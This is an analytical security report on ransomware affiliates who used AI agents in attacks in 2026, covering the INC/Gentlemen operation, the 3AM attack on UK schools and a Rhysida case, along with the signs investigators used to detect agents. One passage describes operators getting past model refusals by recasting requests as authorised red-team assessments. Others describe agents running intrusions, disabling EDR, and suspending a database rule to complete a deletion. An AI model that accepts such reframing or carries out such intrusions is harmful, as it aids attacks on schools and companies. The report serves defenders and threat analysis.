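Two more cases of ransomware affiliates using AI agents became public in autumn 2026. In October, SOCRadar described an operation by affiliates of two groups, INC and The Gentlemen, who had left seven servers open to the internet. SOCRadar could read what the attackers had asked their agents to do, but knew about the victims mostly from the attackers' own records. In November, the security company Bitdefender described an attack on British schools by an affiliate of the 3AM group. It could see the damage in the schools' network and inferred from traces that the attackers had used a model.

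### The INC and Gentlemen operation

The ransomware group The Gentlemen accounted for 300 incidents in three months, more than any other group, as Palmer reported in *The Gentlemen Overtakes Qilin as Most Prolific Ransomware Threat* (2026). It recruits affiliates by promising them 90 percent of each ransom. The usual share is 80 percent, according to a Check Point analysis that Krebs quotes in *Who Runs the Ransomware Group ‘The Gentlemen?’* (2026).

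SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) attributes the operation to affiliates of both groups. The main attacker, who seems to speak Russian, also supplied infrastructure to partners who worked with different groups, which may be why both names come up. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports 8,257 messages in 133 sessions from one exposed directory.

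The attackers ran their agents through OpenCode, an open-source harness, and reached commercial models through OpenRouter, the intermediary that the card thieves also used. BushidoToken (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus and Moonshot's Kimi in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*.

The attackers' own system, called Phantom, connected the agent to 32 sets of tools through the Model Context Protocol. The tools covered everything from reconnaissance to extortion, and one set was for negotiating with victims and pricing ransoms. These tools alone don't prove that a model ever set a price or wrote to a victim.

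Phantom's operator wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step, although Phantom's full name includes the word "autonomous". SOCRadar calls this "AI-executed, human-approved". How much control the operator had depends on how carefully they read each proposal. At 30 seconds per message, reading all 8,257 messages would take about 69 hours, which is feasible over several weeks. But a person who approves hundreds of steps may eventually start approving them without much thought.

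When a model refused a request, the operator usually rewrote it as an authorised red-team assessment, much as Aurora's operators did. The operator could easily have sent the refused request to another company's model through OpenRouter instead, but presumably found that rewording worked often enough or preferred a particular model's results.

The agents also kept shared records of victims, stolen passwords and the progress of each attack, much as the agent in the Mexican government attacks did. A partner could in principle use these records to take over an attack without a long explanation. Recorded passwords are especially useful because people reuse them. At one victim, a single password opened the VPN, the servers, the remote administration software, the backups and the system that managed the company's security products. SOCRadar considers password reuse the main factor that extended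 the attackers' reach. A human attacker could have exploited it too, but an agent can try a password on far more systems.

### Targets and confirmed break-ins

The operation targeted an estimated 62 organisations, though it did not necessarily break into all of them. Some of the attackers' methods were much closer to ready for use than others.

| Type of system with the flaw | Status in the attackers' records |
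|---|---|
| Remote-support software | In active use |
| A server that manages security software on employees' computers | In active use |
| A control panel for web hosting | In active use |
| A remote-access gateway | Prepared for targets, with no confirmed compromise |
| A website publishing system | Attack code developed |
| Another website publishing system, and a gateway for AI models | Attack code developed or only mentioned |

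An organisation could therefore be on a target list because it owned a vulnerable gateway, even if the attackers never entered its network. They clearly did break into other organisations, including the one with the reused password. In those networks they tried to become domain administrators, then looked for files belonging to executives and to the finance, personnel and legal departments, and copied them out through a tunnel.

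The number of these attacks that ended in encryption is harder to determine. Ahmed (2026) reports in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* that the servers held 46 builds of encryption programs. Ransomware groups often make a separate build for each victim, so the affiliates may have prepared attacks on dozens of companies. But one company may need several builds for different kinds of computer, and some builds may never have run. The Hacker News writes only that the attackers escalated "toward ransomware deployment".

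The attackers' logs show mixed results against companies' endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. One method was to install a genuine but flawed driver, a small program that Windows trusts to control hardware, and use the flaw to shut down the EDR software. The reported failures are believable, since the attackers had no obvious reason to invent them. The records of successful break-ins should be treated with more caution, because an agent may have written them.

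### What was new in the operation

Most of the steps are common in ransomware attacks. Affiliates of many groups break in through unpatched internet-facing systems, and the driver trick is common enough that the industry has a name for it. The Gentlemen's affiliates also shared information about targets before this case came to light. Sophos' *GOLD SHERWOOD*, a profile of the criminals behind the group, describes internal chats that leaked in May 2026, which included a list of vulnerable firewalls and a list of VPN passwords that affiliates had guessed. The chats also suggest that affiliates used DeepSeek's models, although Sophos could not tell how.

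SOCRadar describes a system in which agents carried out the intrusions themselves, while the human chose the victim and approved the steps. Giving agents this much of the attack seems new. Aurora's operators, by contrast, gave their agent access to a network but, as far as we know, copied out the files themselves. The agents SOCRadar describes also kept shared records that were more extensive than the lists affiliates pass around in a chat.

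This cost the affiliate a reported $23,900 in OpenRouter charges, or about $385 for each of the 62 targets. BushidoToken lists the price of running agents as one reason successful affiliates avoid them. However, an affiliate who keeps 90 percent of a ransom would recover this from a single payment of about $26,600, much less than the seven-figure payments that BushidoToken says affiliates seek from large companies. In another case that SOCRadar investigated, an INC affiliate spent only $4,500 on an agent that attacked firewalls and then, reportedly, the Active Directory systems and virtual machine servers behind them.

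The evidence that affiliates used agents in real attacks is strong because it includes their requests and thousands of messages. How well the agents performed is less certain, since that evidence comes from one company's analysis of the attackers' files and the press coverage only repeats that analysis.

### The 3AM attack on British schools

3AM is an older and smaller operation. According to RansomLook's *3am*, criminals first used its program as a fallback when another group's ransomware, LockBit, failed to run. Its affiliates steal and encrypt data. Sophos' *A familiar playbook with a twist* describes an earlier 3AM attack that used the same email flood and fake help-desk call as one Aurora attack. Bitdefender could not determine how the attackers got into the schools.

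The victim was an estate of schools in the UK with several separate Active Directory domains. Coker (2026), in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*, gives the sequence of events:

- On 10 September, the attackers took stored passwords from the backup system and decrypted them.
- On 12 and 13 September, they used stolen administrator credentials to test whether they could run commands on other computers.
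- On 14 September, they created two hidden domain administrator accounts by different methods. They then copied 40 finance-related files and sent them to their own server.
- On 19 September, they connected three domains, reached 50 machines, tried to remove the EDR software and encrypted 37 of the machines.

Ladner (2026), in *Kriminelle Mensch-Maschine-Teamarbeit bei Ransomware-Attacke auf Schule in Großbritannien*, adds that the attackers deleted system-state backups, which administrators use to restore Windows and Active Directory after a failure. Ladner counts about 47 affected systems instead of 50, perhaps because the two articles count different things.

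The attackers connected the domains through trusts, settings that let accounts from one domain log on in another. Organisations have legitimate uses for trusts, such as letting a teacher who works at two schools keep one account. The attackers could use them to reach computers in other domains from a hidden administrator account in one. Trusts are fiddly to set up because both sides need matching settings, each domain has to be able to find the other by name, and one wrong detail stops the trust from working. The attackers finished in about three hours, running diagnostic checks and restarting a Windows service along the way.

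In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu thinks a model is well suited to this kind of work because fixing each problem means reading an error message and trying again, but calls this an interpretation and "not a finding". The evidence that the attackers used an agent is weaker here than for the commands they ran on 13 September. This matters because the trusts caused much of the harm by letting the attackers move between schools.

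### How the investigators recognised an agent

The main clue was the time between commands. On 13 September, the attackers ran a command on another machine, then ran it again unchanged 41 seconds later. After another 49 seconds they changed one part of it, and 47 seconds after that they rewrote it completely for a different Windows tool.

Over nine retries, the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds, however large the change to the command. A person can change a word in a few seconds but usually needs longer to rewrite a whole command, while a model does both quickly. Starting a new task took minutes, and the simpler commands before the retries had been two to sixteen minutes apart. Baciu concludes that a person was probably reading results and choosing the next task while a model dealt with the failures.

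Ladner writes that only agents could have worked this fast. Baciu makes the weaker claim that a person writing by hand would be expected to take noticeably longer. A skilled attacker could also have prepared both versions of the command in advance and pasted in the second when the first failed.

The delays were rather long for an agent working alone. Trend Micro describes an extortion attack, JADEPUFFER, that an agent reportedly carried out on its own. When the agent couldn't log in to a new administrator account, it found the faulty password hash, deleted the account, created a corrected one and checked that it worked, all in about 31 seconds. The 3AM attackers took longer to repeat one unchanged command. Their malware may have contacted them only at intervals, or a person may have been approving each retry. Bitdefender never had access to the attackers' computer, so it doesn't know which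 model they used or where it ran. It also can't rule out that someone was copying commands and results between the network and a chatbot.

The commands also suggested that the attackers used an AI model. They tried to reach the backup software through the wrong port (a numbered entry point on a computer) and with a login method that didn't match the manufacturer's manual. A model can easily make these mistakes when it relies on its training. The scripts also labelled their own output, created files to confirm that steps had finished, and came in numbered versions.

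Investigators have reported similar signs in other attacks. Northwave's *How AI is changing the ransomware kill chain* describes scripts with one victim's computer names, network addresses and passwords written into them. Several had comments about a "pentest". Northwave wondered why the attackers had made so many custom scripts when they had already achieved their aim by other means. AI is a plausible explanation because it makes such scripts very easy to produce. In the JADEPUFFER case, UV Cyber points to comments explaining the purpose of each step, and to corrections that addressed the exact cause of each failure. For example, when a database rule blocked a deletion, the agent suspended the rule, finished the deletion and restored the rule.

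Each of these signs has another possible explanation.

| Sign | Why it suggests a model | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Large and small changes take equally long | A model can rewrite a command quickly | Someone prepared the commands in advance |
| Plausible but wrong technical details | The model is relying on its training | Someone guessed or used an old manual |
| Numbered scripts with labelled output | Models often write code this way | A tidy programmer, or code copied from one |
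| Many scripts made for one victim | An agent can produce them at little cost | A patient attacker, or a program that fills in a template |
| Corrections that address the exact fault | The model has read the error message | A skilled person has read it |

Several weak signs can add up to good evidence if they are independent. Three independent signs, each four times as likely if the attackers used a model than if they didn't, would multiply the odds that they used one by 64 (4³). But the numbered scripts and the labelled output could both come from one tidy programmer, so they shouldn't count as two signs. The timing and the wrong login details are more independent, and together they make Bitdefender's explanation the most likely one. They still don't show how much of the attack the model handled. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*,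 writes that the attackers relied "heavily on AI", but nine retries and a few untidy scripts aren't enough to support that claim.

### What was new in the school attack

Hardly any of the techniques were new. Bitdefender describes the stolen backup passwords, extra administrator accounts, domain trusts and built-in Windows tools as typical of ransomware attacks. It found one technique unusual, using the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) to carry data, but that isn't evidence of AI.

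Only the division of labour was new, and mainly to Bitdefender, which calls the attack the first of its kind it has documented in Europe. Aurora's operators had already used an agent against Belgian and German companies four months earlier. Bitdefender expects more such attacks in 2027, because a model can take over repetitive work without requiring money or skill that the attackers lack.

Ladner describes the retries as easy to detect. New trusts between domains are also rare, so an alert for each one would take little work and rarely be a false alarm. But the attackers reached the 50 machines from a computer that the schools' security software didn't manage.

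### How common agents are among ransomware groups

BushidoToken, an analyst who tracks ransomware attacks, argued on 22 November that most leading affiliates still avoid agents. They often buy access to companies from brokers, so they have little need for an agent to find a way in. Large companies have security staff on duty day and night, and an agent that attracts their attention could cost the affiliate a large ransom. Requests to commercial models also leave records with the provider. Affiliates could avoid this by running their own models, but export controls make the necessary chips expensive and hard to get in Russia.

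The argument about access is weaker than it looks, because Aurora's operators already had access too and used Cursor for the work inside the network. The argument about noise is better because it fits the retries in the schools and Aurora's orders to its agent to be less conspicuous. BushidoToken's list of known cases includes neither Aurora nor 3AM.

BushidoToken named Akira, Qilin and Rhysida as groups whose affiliates were absent from the trend. A week later, IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) reported that CloudSEK had found a Rhysida affiliate's exposed server. It contained notes in fluent Russian and evidence that OpenCode was used in the attacks. Cisco's security researchers had already found signs that Qilin used AI, as Takeda reported in *Ransomware incidents in Japan in the first half of 2026*, but those signs don't necessarily mean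 that Qilin had an agent working inside a network.

The Rhysida affiliate worked much like the affiliate in the INC and Gentlemen case. The agent handled reconnaissance and tools, and kept notes between sessions. The operator set the targets and approved sensitive actions, and the notes included an instruction not to test stolen passwords without permission. Most of the operator's attempts failed. One scan checked hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for a single flaw and led to no confirmed break-ins. The attempts that succeeded used leaked passwords and one unpatched flaw in a data-analysis program.
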